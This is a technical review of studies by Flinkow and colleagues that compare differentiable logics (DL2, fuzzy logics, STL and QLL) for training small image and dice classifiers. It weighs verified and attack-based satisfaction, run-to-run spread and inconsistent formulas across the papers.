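| Training | Label correct | Passes own-loss attack | Passes attack with QLL's loss | Verified at 0.1 | Verified at 0.2 | Unknown at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
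| Baseline | 87.4 | – | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| STL | 84.6 | 70.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| QLL | 79.5 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 56.0 | 23.2 | 36.8 |

QLL again ranks last under the own-loss attack and first under the verifier. It was the only logic with any proofs at the full radius, but it reduced accuracy by almost eight points, compared with one and a half on MNIST. Clothes are harder to tell apart than digits, and a shirt and a coat can look much the same after every pixel changes by 0.2. Flinkow and colleagues rank the logics by accuracy multiplied by verified satisfaction. That score puts QLL first here regardless of its accuracy, because every other logic scores 0. A developer who values correct labels over proofs might prefer one of the others.

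DL2 came second on MNIST, but Marabou proved nothing for DL2 or STL at the full radius on Fashion-MNIST. At half the radius, DL2 and STL are less than two points apart.

### Clothing and footwear

The third image requirement sorts eight Fashion-MNIST classes into clothing (T-shirt, pullover, dress, coat and shirt) and footwear (sandal, sneaker and ankle boot). For a picture from either group, the correct class must score at least as high as every class in the other group. A network may therefore classify a shirt as a coat, but it must not score "sneaker" above "shirt" for that picture. The training radius was 0.1.

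This requirement joins three or five comparisons with "and", so it could have revealed differences between the fuzzy logics, but the study has no results for those logics here. It does include results for several values of ν and p, which show how much the smoothness of the connectives matters.

| Training | Label correct (%) | Passes own-loss attack (%) | Passes attack with QLL's loss (%) | Verified at 0.05 (%) | Verified at 0.1 (%) | Unknown at 0.1 (%) |
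|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 54.0 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 85.6 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| STL, ν = 1 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 58.3 | 85.0 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 34.4 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 79.2 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 |
| QLL, p = 2 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 90.4 ± 12.6 | 8.2 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |

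All five baseline networks scored 19.0, which may reflect how the test works. The requirement holds automatically for pictures of trousers and bags, which belong to neither group. These make up a fifth of Fashion-MNIST, so a random subset of 100 pictures could easily contain 19 of them. If it did, the baseline networks were verified on exactly those pictures and no others.

Every logic would then start from 19 per cent. On the other 81 pictures, verified satisfaction would be about 15 per cent for DL2, 8 per cent for STL with ν = 5 and 84 per cent for QLL with p = 5. The logics would rank in the same order, but DL2 and STL would look much weaker than in the published table.

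The own-loss attack is almost no use for comparing the logics here, because it puts all three between 99.0 and 99.8 per cent, with QLL marginally behind. The attack with QLL's loss finds violations for 38 per cent of pictures with DL2. DL2 can therefore satisfy the requirement on at most 62 per cent of pictures, well short of the 87.2 per cent that Marabou proved for QLL with p = 5.

QLL's loss has no lower limit on this requirement, because the correct class belongs to one group and the rivals to the other, so no comparison is fixed at 0. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the groups even after every comparison holds. This probably helps verification, since a wide gap leaves room for points that the attack never tried, but it lowers accuracy by two or three points. STL's loss also keeps falling as the margins grow, yet its networks did no better than DL2's, so rewarding wide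 margins is not enough to improve verification.

The softest version of QLL, with p = 1, had the highest verified satisfaction. The paper's main results table uses p = 5, so it understates QLL's best result on this constraint. The 10-point difference is smaller than the spread between seeds for p = 5, and five networks per setting are too few to establish that softer versions are better.

### Does QLL always come first?

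Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL performed consistently better than every other logic in their experiments. Their verifier results on classification robustness and the clothing and footwear rule support this for the logics they tested. On strong classification robustness, however, QLL and STL tie at 93.4 per cent on MNIST, and all their other published figures for this requirement match too. The requirement is a single comparison with no connectives, and both logics translate it as the same difference, so training produced the same networks. On one of the dice constraints, QLL falls slightly behind STL when both parameters are 5.

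The tie also reveals a misprint in the paper's QLL formula for strong classification robustness, where the comparison is reversed. Minimising the formula as printed would push the correct class's score below the threshold. The software must use the intended direction, or Marabou could not have proved the requirement for more than 90 per cent of the pictures.

The claim is hardest to assess for the fuzzy logics, because the study's only test of them on image classifiers was for classification robustness on MNIST. It did not test them on strong classification robustness, where they had roughly matched DL2 in 2025 at a radius of 0.2. The failure of all four on MNIST may therefore be specific to classification robustness, which is a conjunction of ten comparisons.

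## The dice constraints

The verified image requirements so far contain no "or". Flinkow and colleagues introduced it in the dice task of the 2026 study, where a network has to name the three visible faces of a die from a photograph. Two opposite faces are never visible together, so some answers are impossible for any photograph.

Flinkow and colleagues rolled real dice, photographed them and labelled the visible faces by hand. The set has 340 colour pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, 272 for training and 68 for testing. The network resembles the one for digits, but it takes three colour channels and returns six scores, one for each face. A positive score means the network predicts that the face is visible.

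The opposite faces of a die are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. The labels include 156 ones and 184 sixes, a total of 340, and each of the other two pairs also totals 340. One would expect this if every photograph shows exactly one face of each pair.

### "Not both" and "exactly one"

If each number stands for "the network predicts this face", the two constraints are:

- *Not both*: (not 1 or not 6) and (not 2 or not 5) and (not 3 or not 4)
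- *Exactly one*: the same three conditions, and (1 or 6) and (2 or 5) and (3 or 4)

Classification robustness requires the correct class to score at least as high as every other class, whereas a constraint with "or" can be satisfied in more than one way. If the network predicts both 1 and 6, lowering either score fixes the mistake, and the logic's formula for "or" determines which score falls faster.

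Suppose the two scores are 2 and 0.5. DL2 multiplies the violations, so its loss is 1, with a slope of 0.5 for the higher score and 2 for the lower one. QLL with p = 5 puts more than 99.9 per cent of its slope on the lower score. Neither constraint depends on the correct label, so if the lower score belongs to the face in the photograph, the constraint loss pushes the correct score down and only the prediction loss counteracts it. DL2's "or" also has smaller slopes near the boundary. When both scores are 0.1, each slope is only 0.1, whereas DL2's "and" keeps a slope of 1 for every violated part.

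"Exactly one" is much harder to satisfy over a whole region than "not both". If the scores for 1 and 6 are the coordinates of a point, "not both" rules out only the quadrant where both are positive, and the other three quadrants form one connected area. "Exactly one" allows only two quadrants, which touch at the origin. Small changes to a photograph move the point continuously, so if the network's answer switches from 1 to 6 within the region, the point must enter a forbidden quadrant or pass exactly through the origin. In practice, the network has to give the same answer throughout the region, though not necessarily the right one. Under "not both", it can switch by predicting neither face in between.

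A developer who wanted only this guarantee could give the network three outputs, one for each pair of opposite faces, and use the sign of each output to choose between the two faces. The constraint would then hold for every picture without adding a constraint loss to training.

### Verified satisfaction

Flinkow and colleagues trained the networks at a radius of 4/255 (about 0.016) and verified them at that radius and at half of it. They used a far larger radius, 0.2, for digits. The photographs column in the tables shows the verified percentage as an average number of photographs out of 68.

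For "not both", the results were:

| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Verified at 2/255 (%) | Verified at 4/255 (%) | Photographs verified at 4/255 | Unknown at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.8 ± 4.7 | 40.9 ± 17.8 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| DL2 | 83.7 ± 1.5 | 44.4 ± 17.4 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Gödel | 83.8 ± 4.7 | 40.9 ± 17.8 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 83.8 ± 4.7 | 40.9 ± 17.8 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
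| Product | 83.6 ± 3.9 | 41.2 ± 19.4 | 12.9 ± 13.2 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Yager | 82.9 ± 2.6 | 45.3 ± 18.5 | 11.8 ± 11.3 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 83.8 ± 2.8 | 90.0 ± 7.9 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 82.9 ± 3.9 | 88.8 ± 6.2 | 69.7 ± 17.4 | 47.4 | 2.4 |

For "exactly one", they were:

| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Verified at 2/255 (%) | Verified at 4/255 (%) | Photographs verified at 4/255 | Unknown at 4/255 (%) |
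|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.8 ± 4.7 | 27.6 ± 14.5 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| DL2 | 83.7 ± 2.1 | 25.3 ± 11.5 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Gödel | 83.4 ± 1.6 | 30.1 ± 11.4 | 2.9 ± 4.2 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 84.4 ± 3.2 | 31.9 ± 8.4 | 5.9 ± 6.2 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Product | 84.2 ± 1.9 | 30.9 ± 6.4 | 3.4 ± 3.4 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| Yager | 85.9 ± 2.1 | 28.9 ± 11.9 | 3.4 ± 3.1 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
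| STL, ν = 5 | 82.9 ± 3.4 | 34.7 ± 16.6 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 82.5 ± 4.4 | 42.4 ± 14.7 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

On "not both", STL and QLL give at least five times as many proofs as any other logic, with no clear loss of accuracy. Which of the two does better depends on the smoothness setting. STL ranges from 71.5 per cent with ν = 10 to 82.4 with ν = 1, and QLL from 69.7 with p = 5 to 82.9 with p = 2. Their best results differ by less than half a photograph.

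On "exactly one", QLL and STL both fall to 15 per cent or less, as might be expected from the geometry. QLL leads STL by about three photographs, which is less than half the spread between seeds.

The attacks reveal little of this. On "not both", all seven logics score between 95 and 98 per cent under own-loss attacks at these settings. The attack with QLL's loss separates STL and QLL from the rest but is still weak. On the Gödel networks, it found violations for about 45 per cent of photographs, while Marabou found counterexamples for 82 per cent.

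### One or two photographs

Each of the 68 photographs counts for 1.47 percentage points. On "not both", DL2 leads Yager, the lowest of the five older logics, by 1.2 photographs, but the baseline networks alone have a standard deviation of about eight photographs. At half the radius, Yager moves from last to first among the five, about three photographs ahead of the lowest.

Łukasiewicz and Gödel differ by two photographs on the "exactly one" constraint. Marabou timed out on an average of seven photographs per Gödel network, enough that resolving them could reverse the order. None of the five logics matched the baseline's average at the full radius.

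The "exactly one" averages also appear to come from fewer than the five networks the study describes. Five networks with 68 photographs each give 340 results, so every average should be a multiple of 1/340. All the "not both" averages are, but product and Yager have 3.4 per cent on "exactly one", while 11 out of 340 is 3.2 per cent and 12 is 3.5. Seven out of 204 is 3.4 per cent, which would mean three networks. Gödel's figures match two networks, one with no proofs and one with four proofs. Łukasiewicz's figures don't match five networks either. With so few networks, a two-photograph gap is almost no help to a developer choosing a logic.

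### Earlier runs with a larger DL2 lead

DL2 had looked much better on the dice in earlier presentations. Flinkow (2025) reported results for "not both" at the same radius of 4/255 in *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch*. Marabou proved the constraint for 10 of 63 photographs with the baseline, 22 of 51 with DL2, and 68 of 68 with the group's own unnamed logic. The smaller denominators suggest that he left out queries that timed out. In March 2026, Flinkow and Monahan reported 20.6 per cent for the baseline and 51.5 per cent for DL2. Two months later, DL2's lead over the baseline was less than one photograph.

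The October figures seem to come from one network per method. DL2's standard deviation in the 2026 study is 11 photographs, so a single DL2 network could easily produce a lead of that size by chance. The set-up may also have changed.

In the October table, the attack found violations for all but three photographs with the baseline, yet Marabou proved the constraint for ten. Both results can't be right for the same network and radius, so the attack may have used a larger radius. An earlier run, reported in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025), used a larger radius of 16/255, and Marabou proved the constraint for no photographs with the baseline, DL2 or Gödel.

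These slides also help interpret the accuracy column. Flinkow reports a baseline accuracy of 84.6 per cent, which matches 345 of 408 faces but no whole number of the 68 photographs. Accuracy therefore probably counts each of the six yes-or-no answers for each photograph separately.

### Two logics with the baseline's results

On "not both", the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the baseline exactly in accuracy, verified satisfaction at both radii and unknown shares, including the standard deviations. So many matches are unlikely to be chance, and the networks most likely have the same weights as the baseline networks. This would happen if training started from the same random seed and the constraint loss had no slope, since only the data would then affect the weights. The rows differ from the baseline only in random-sample satisfaction and the attack with QLL's loss, both of which involve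 random draws.

Whether the loss really was flat depends on how the software turned "not 1" into a number. There are at least three plausible ways.

The first applies the paper's negation to the network's probability for the face. In Gödel logic, "not x" is 1 only when x is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. A network's probability is practically never exactly 0, so "not 1" and "not 6" are both 0, and the loss is 1 for every picture. The paper gives product logic the same negation, so the product loss would also be flat. Łukasiewicz logic uses 1 − x. With probabilities of 0.7 for 1 and 0.6 for 6, "not 1 or not 6" has the value 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and lowering either probability raises this value.

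The second way replaces the negation with a comparison, "score ≤ 0". This seems more likely, because Flinkow's slides list comparisons, "and", "or", implication and equivalence among the software's common operations, but not negation. Under the 2025 comparison's fuzzy rule, a positive score s gives 1 − s/s = 0, and any other score gives 1. Affeldt and colleagues' rule gives the same result. The truth value jumps between 0 and 1 with no slope on either side, so all four fuzzy losses would be flat.

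The third way compares the probability with 0.5. When the probability is above 0.5, "probability ≤ 0.5" has a truth value of 1/(probability + 0.5), which is at least 0.67. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds two such values and always reaches its cap of 1, so the constraint counts as satisfied even when the network violates it. Yager's "or" with exponent 2 has a slope only when both probabilities are high, for example when both exceed 0.92. Gödel and product logic would have a slope whenever the network predicts both faces.

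| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product | Yager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published row matches the baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss using the paper's negation | Flat | Has a slope | Flat | Has a slope |
| Loss using "score ≤ 0" | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Loss using "probability ≤ 0.5" | Has a slope | Flat | Has a slope | Slope only if both are high |

None of the three explanations fits all four rows. "Score ≤ 0" accounts for both matches but also predicts two that don't occur, and "probability ≤ 0.5" is wrong only about Gödel. The software's PyPI page, *Property-Driven Machine Learning*, lists classes for robustness, output limits and groups, but none for dice, so it doesn't settle the question.

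The claim that the Gödel and Łukasiewicz losses were flat is therefore an inference from the matching rows, and the cause of the flatness remains uncertain. If the losses were flat, these two logics had no effect on training, so the "not both" experiment compared only DL2, product and Yager among the five older logics.

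## Whether any ranking holds across studies and settings

None of the five older logics (DL2, Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager) leads consistently. Which one ranks first depends on the requirement, and most of the gaps between their verification results are too small to trust. QLL has a steadier record, but that record comes from one study by QLL's designers.

### The studies side by side

Bold type in the last column marks the three tests in which Marabou checked networks trained with each of the five logics. The second-to-last column ranks the logics by attack-based satisfaction, except for the 2023 preview, which checked only the pictures themselves. The ranking for the 2026 study uses the own-loss attack, with ν and p set to 5.

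| Study | Logics | Data and requirement | Network | Runs and loss weights | First without a verifier | First by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ślusarz and colleagues, 2023 | All five, STL | MNIST: standard robustness | Two layers | Several fixed weights | No figures | – |
| Research preview, 2023 | All five | Class similarity; traffic-sign groups | Image classifiers | No spread given; grid search | Łukasiewicz, but product on CIFAR-10 | – |
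| 2025 comparison, training | All five | Standard robustness; sign groups; if-then rules | Convolutional | No spread given; GradNorm | Fuzzy logic on robustness; Łukasiewicz on signs and CIFAR-10; product on digits | – |
| 2025 comparison, Marabou | DL2, one fuzzy version | MNIST: strong classification robustness | Small convolutional | One network each | Tie | DL2 from radius 0.2 upwards |
| 2025 framework paper | DL2, fuzzy logic; all five on one property | MNIST: standard robustness; drone | Convolutional; 64 and 32 hidden units | No spread given; GradNorm | DL2 on MNIST and two drone properties; fuzzy logic on one; one tie | – |
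| Kessler and colleagues, 2025 | DL2, Gödel | Drone | Structures differed | One network each | – | Gödel |
| 2026 study | All five, STL, QLL | MNIST: classification robustness | Small convolutional | Five seeds; fixed gradient ratio | Gödel | **QLL; DL2 among the five** |
| 2026 study | All five, STL, QLL | Dice: "not both" | Small convolutional | Five seeds; fixed gradient ratio | Yager | **STL; DL2 among the five** |
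| 2026 study | All five, STL, QLL | Dice: "exactly one" | Small convolutional | Apparently fewer than five for some logics; fixed gradient ratio | Łukasiewicz and product | **QLL; Łukasiewicz among the five** |
| 2026 study | DL2, STL, QLL | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST: strong classification robustness | Small convolutional | Five seeds; fixed gradient ratio | Three-way tie | STL and QLL tie |
| 2026 study | DL2, STL, QLL | Fashion-MNIST: classification robustness | Small convolutional | Five seeds; fixed gradient ratio | STL | QLL |
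| 2026 study | DL2, STL, QLL | Fashion-MNIST: clothing and footwear | Small convolutional | Five seeds; fixed gradient ratio | DL2 and STL tie | QLL |

The verified evidence on all five logics comes from one paper, and two of its three tests use the same 68 photographs of dice.

### Changing the requirement, the radius and the data

The next table ranks the five older logics by verified satisfaction in those three tests. An equals sign marks a tie. Marabou checked the same networks at both radii.

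| Logic | MNIST, radius 0.1 | MNIST, radius 0.2 | "Not both", 2/255 | "Not both", 4/255 | "Exactly one", 2/255 | "Exactly one", 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Gödel | 2= | 2= | 4= | 3= | 3 | 5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 2= | 2= | 4= | 3= | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 2= | 2= | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2= |
| Yager | 2= | 2= | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2= |

DL2 ranks first on classification robustness at both radii but last on "exactly one" at the smaller radius. Yager drops from first to last on "not both" when the radius doubles. The dice ranks can depend on one or two photographs, so these changes may be due to chance, but they don't support a fixed order either.

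The ranking of DL2 and STL also varies, and the gap between them is sometimes large. On strong classification robustness at a radius of 0.1, Marabou verified 24.2 per cent of MNIST pictures for DL2 and 93.4 per cent for STL. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.2, the figures were 15.2 and 99.0 per cent. STL was also ahead on both dice constraints, while DL2 was ahead on MNIST classification robustness and, narrowly, on the clothing and footwear rule. In this study, STL did better when the requirement was a single comparison or contained "or", and DL2 did slightly better when "and" joined several comparisons.

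Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on two datasets at the same radius only for classification robustness. QLL came first on both datasets, while DL2 came second on MNIST but tied with STL at 0 on Fashion-MNIST. For strong classification robustness, they changed the training radius and the threshold along with the dataset. They did not verify any networks trained with fuzzy logics on Fashion-MNIST, so it is unknown whether the order of the four fuzzy logics by verified satisfaction depends on the dataset.

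In tests that don't use a verifier, a change of settings can reverse the ranking on a single dataset. Łukasiewicz came last among the logics on traffic signs in the test Flinkow and colleagues reported in 2024, but first in the 2025 version.

The choice of score matters too. On the CIFAR-10 class-similarity rules in the 2025 comparison, four reasonable scores give four different winners:

| Score | First | Value (%) |
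|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | DL2 | 65.5 |
| Attack-based satisfaction | Łukasiewicz | 97.1 |
| Product of these two | Gödel | 50.7 |
| The same product, multiplied by random-sample satisfaction | Goguen (product logic) | 40.8 |

Flinkow and colleagues highlight Goguen's row as the best result, which fits the last score. However, they describe picking each network's best epoch by the product of accuracy and attack-based satisfaction, and Gödel scores highest on that measure.

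### Architecture and training settings

No study in the table trained two architectures on the same data and requirement while holding the other settings fixed. Every network in the 2026 study has the same basic convolutional design. The drone controllers differ in design, but also in data and requirements. The traffic-sign network changed between 2024 and 2025, along with the radius, the attack and several other settings, so the reversal can't be traced to the architecture.

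Researchers have done little testing of training settings either. For the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, the learning rate and the 0.5 ratio between the two gradients. They varied only the softness of STL and QLL, setting ν and p to 1, 2, 5 and 10 on two of the constraints. They left Yager's exponent at 2, although changing it would have moved that logic towards Łukasiewicz or Gödel.

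On clothing and footwear, softness makes no difference to the order. QLL's lowest result is 87.2 per cent, DL2 has 31.0 and STL's highest is 28.4. On "not both", it decides the winner:

| Softness (ν or p) | STL verified (%) | QLL verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 73.8 | 82.9 |
| 5 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 72.1 |

The lead switches between STL and QLL at every step. Pairing every STL setting with every QLL setting gives sixteen comparisons, and each logic leads in eight.

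Trying four settings also gives STL and QLL an advantage when their best results are compared with DL2's only result. This does not matter on these two constraints, because even QLL's weakest settings beat DL2 by more than 50 points.

The two Marabou studies suggest that settings can matter as much as the choice of logic. Both trained small networks with DL2 for strong classification robustness on MNIST and verified them at a radius of 0.1, allowing 30 seconds per picture. Marabou proved the requirement for 99.0 per cent of pictures (495 of 500) in the 2025 comparison and 24.2 per cent in the 2026 study.

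The most obvious difference is the training radius, which was 0.4 in 2025 and 0.1 in 2026. A network trained on a region much wider than the one being verified has some margin. The 2026 DL2 networks fit this explanation, because their verified share rose to 95.6 per cent at half their training radius. But the baselines also differed, even though they trained without any radius. Marabou verified 39.0 per cent of pictures for the 2025 baseline and 2.0 per cent for the 2026 one. The two studies also used different thresholds on the correct class's score (3 in 2025 and 0.7 in 2026) and different methods for weighting the losses.

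DL2 trained at 0.4 had a higher verified share at 0.1 than QLL trained at 0.1, which reached 93.4 per cent. The figures come from different set-ups, so they don't show that DL2 is better, but they do show that a developer could gain a great deal by training on a wider region. Nobody has checked whether QLL keeps its lead when every logic is trained that way.

After the 2025 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues doubted that one logic could be named best for arbitrary constraints, datasets and networks, because there are so many settings to choose. They recommended studying which properties a logic needs for different kinds of constraint.

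### How much one training run can matter

DL2's verified satisfaction on MNIST classification robustness is 10.4 ± 21.6 per cent over five seeds. With 100 pictures per network, that mean corresponds to 52 proofs in total. Suppose one network had all 52 and the other four had none:

- The successful network is 41.6 points above the mean, and each of the others is 10.4 below it.
- The squared deviations add up to 41.6² + 4 × 10.4² = 2,163.2.
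- Dividing by 4, one less than the number of networks, gives 540.8, whose square root is 23.3.

The published standard deviation, 21.6, is slightly lower. Results of 49, 3, 0, 0 and 0 match it exactly. The three remaining proofs could be spread differently among the weaker networks, but the best network must have had 49, because 48 would make the standard deviation too small and 50 too large. Without that network, DL2's average would be 0.75 per cent, barely above the fuzzy logics' 0.

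DL2's lead over the fuzzy logics is better supported at half the radius. Marabou proved nothing for any fuzzy network there, while DL2 scored 38.6 ± 40.9 per cent, or 193 proofs. Even if one DL2 network had a perfect 100, the wide spread means that a second must have had at least 44 of the remaining 93. At least two DL2 networks therefore did far better than any fuzzy network.

### Unknown results and the size of the leads

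A lead in verified satisfaction can also come from queries the verifier left unanswered. A strict test counts every unanswered query as a failure for the leading logic and a success for its rival. If the leader still has the higher average, the time limit can't explain its lead.

The table shows the results of this test at the training radius, with ν and p set to 5. It also gives the standard error of each lead, a rough measure of how much the lead would vary if the whole experiment were repeated with new seeds. The standard error is the square root of (s₁² + s₂²)/5, where s₁ and s₂ are the published standard deviations of the two logics being compared. A lead smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. This is only a guide, because there are so few networks and the results are so uneven.

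| Requirement | Leader and rival | Lead (points) | Standard error (points) | Leader: verified (%) | Rival: verified plus unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | QLL over DL2 | 69.2 | 6.2 | 93.4 | 53.4 |
| Clothing and footwear | QLL over DL2 | 56.2 | 10.1 | 87.2 | 67.6 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | QLL over DL2 | 35.6 | 14.2 | 46.0 | 36.8 |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | QLL over DL2 | 23.2 | 4.3 | 23.2 | 12.0 |
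| "Exactly one" | QLL over STL | 4.1 | 6.1 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| "Not both" | STL over QLL | 3.8 | 11.5 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | DL2 over product | 10.4 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| "Exactly one" | Łukasiewicz over product | 2.5 | 3.2 or more | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| "Not both" | DL2 over product | 0.6 | 9.3 | 13.5 | 17.3 |

QLL's lead over DL2 passes both tests on all four image requirements in the table. The lead is narrowest on MNIST classification robustness, where QLL has 46.0 per cent and DL2 has at most 36.8. On "exactly one", QLL's lead over STL fails both tests, since STL could reach 15.0 per cent against QLL's 14.7.

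A lead that passes the test for unknowns may still be due to chance. STL's lead over QLL on "not both" passes because Marabou answered nearly all the queries, but the lead is only a third of its standard error.

Among the five older logics, only DL2's lead on MNIST classification robustness holds under the worst-case assumption about unknown verification results, and at the full radius that lead depends on one network. The leads on the dice dataset don't hold under that assumption, and each also depends on one network. No lead in the 2025 Marabou experiment holds under the worst-case assumption.

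### One name, different formulas

"Product" and "Yager" often refer to different formulas in different studies, so combining results by name can mix different logics. In this table, x and y are truth values for the fuzzy logics, and r is Yager's exponent.

| Operator | 2025 comparison | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel, "if x then y" | 1 if x < y, otherwise y; or Kleene–Dienes, max(1 − x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y |
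| Product, "if x then y" | Reichenbach, 1 − x + x · y; or Goguen | Goguen: 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x |
| Yager, "if x then y" | y^x | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise 1 − ((1 − y)^r − (1 − x)^r)^(1/r) |
| DL2, "if A then B" | "Not A, or B" | DL2's rule for "at most" |
| "Not x" in Gödel and product logic | 1 − x | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Fuzzy rule for "x ≤ y" | 1 − max(x − y, 0)/(\|x\| + \|y\|) | No separate rule |

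Łukasiewicz is the only one of the four fuzzy logics with the same "and", "or", "not" and "if" in both papers. The "Gödel" logic in the 2023 preview, which uses the product for "and", matches neither later version.

The difference between the two versions of Yager logic can determine whether a network learns anything from an example. If both parts of an if-then rule have a truth value of 0.5, the 2025 version gives the rule a value of 0.71, so training still pushes it higher. The 2026 version gives the rule full truth and no gradient. Yager's result of 99.57 per cent on the even–odd rules in 2025 therefore doesn't show how the 2026 version would perform on them.

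None of the three verified tests with all five logics contains an if-then rule of this kind, but the formulas for "if" may still have affected them. Flinkow and colleagues write the comparisons in classification robustness as implications, and they list no other way to compare two numbers under fuzzy logic. If the software first turned two scores into truth values of 0.9 and 0.6, the 2025 rule would give "0.9 ≤ 0.6" the same value, 0.80, in all four fuzzy logics, whereas the 2026 implications would give 0.60 in Gödel logic, 0.61 in Yager logic with exponent 2, 0.67 in product logic and 0.70 in Łukasiewicz logic.

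### Shared authors and software

Every study in the first table has Thomas Flinkow or Ekaterina Komendantskaya among its authors. Flinkow and Rosemary Monahan worked on the 2023 preview, both 2025 training papers and the 2026 study. Komendantskaya worked on the 2023 study by Ślusarz and colleagues, the 2025 framework paper, the drone verification and the 2026 study. These papers are better read as one line of research than as independent confirmations of each other.

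Much of the software is also shared. The framework paper extends the library from the 2025 comparison, and the group ran the 2026 experiments with a similar framework from the same public code repository. A mistake in how the code translates a connective could therefore carry over from one paper to the next.

The 2026 study may also favour QLL, because QLL's designers chose the constraints, the gradient ratio and the range of softness values. Using the same training settings for every logic reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments "purely demonstrative" because the networks, datasets and constraints are small and simple.

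The code, data and scripts are public, so another group could repeat the experiments. Running them again with new seeds would test whether DL2's one successful MNIST network can be reproduced. Changing the gradient ratio, the training radius and the architecture one at a time would show whether QLL's lead depends on any of them.

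## Proposed explanations, tested against the verified results

QLL's lead on the image requirements is too large to attribute to chance, but nobody has established its cause. Flinkow and colleagues call this gap the biggest limitation of their 2026 study. They discuss shadow-lifting, the range of values a loss can take, and smooth versions of minimum and maximum as possible causes. The 2025 comparison also considers how well a logic preserves the laws of ordinary reasoning. Each idea implies a ranking of the logics, which the Marabou results either support or contradict.

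### Shadow-lifting

A conjunction is shadow-lifting if improving any one part improves the whole. It is idempotent if "x and x" has the same value as x, and associative if the grouping of the parts doesn't affect the value. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no conjunction can have all three properties.

A short calculation shows why the three conflict. Let a and b be the slopes of a smooth "and" in its first and second inputs when both inputs equal x.

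1. By idempotence, raising both inputs by a tiny amount raises the result by the same amount, so a + b = 1.
2. By associativity and idempotence, "x and (x and y)" equals "x and y". A small change in y passes through "and" twice on the left and once on the right, so b² = b.
3. Shadow-lifting rules out b = 0, which leaves b = 1. The mirror-image argument gives a = 1.
4. The slopes then add up to 2, which contradicts step 1.

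In the 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues state that no "and" can be both associative and shadow-lifting, which omits the theorem's idempotence condition. DL2's sum is a counterexample to their version, because grouping doesn't affect a sum and its slope in each input is always 1. The sum is consistent with the actual theorem because it isn't idempotent, since "x and x" gives 2x.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
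|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | No |
| Yager | No | Yes | No |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL | Yes | No | Yes |
| QLL | No | Yes | Yes |

The two studies differ on whether shadow-lifting matters. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues found that it had less effect than strong slopes. On the traffic signs, the two shadow-lifting logics, DL2 and product, had the lowest attack-based satisfaction of the five. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues wrote that their results confirmed the value of shadow-lifting, because the fuzzy logics did worse than DL2, STL and QLL.

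That comparison mixes several differences, as they partly acknowledge. Most of the fuzzy logics lack shadow-lifting, but all of them have a limited range and a loss that goes flat once a requirement holds. Product logic offers a cleaner test because it shares those two features with the other three fuzzy logics but is shadow-lifting. It did no better on MNIST classification robustness, where Marabou proved nothing for any of the four. DL2 is also shadow-lifting, and it had no reliable lead over the fuzzy logics on the dice.

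One reason may be that shadow-lifting is a property of "and" alone, while training also depends on the comparisons that "and" joins. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and two rivals score 3 and 6. DL2's violations are 0 and 1, and its "and" has a slope of 1 in each. But the first violation stays at 0 when the rival's score rises from 3 to 4, so that rival doesn't affect the DL2 loss until it overtakes the correct class. The same happens in product logic, because a satisfied comparison is already fully true.

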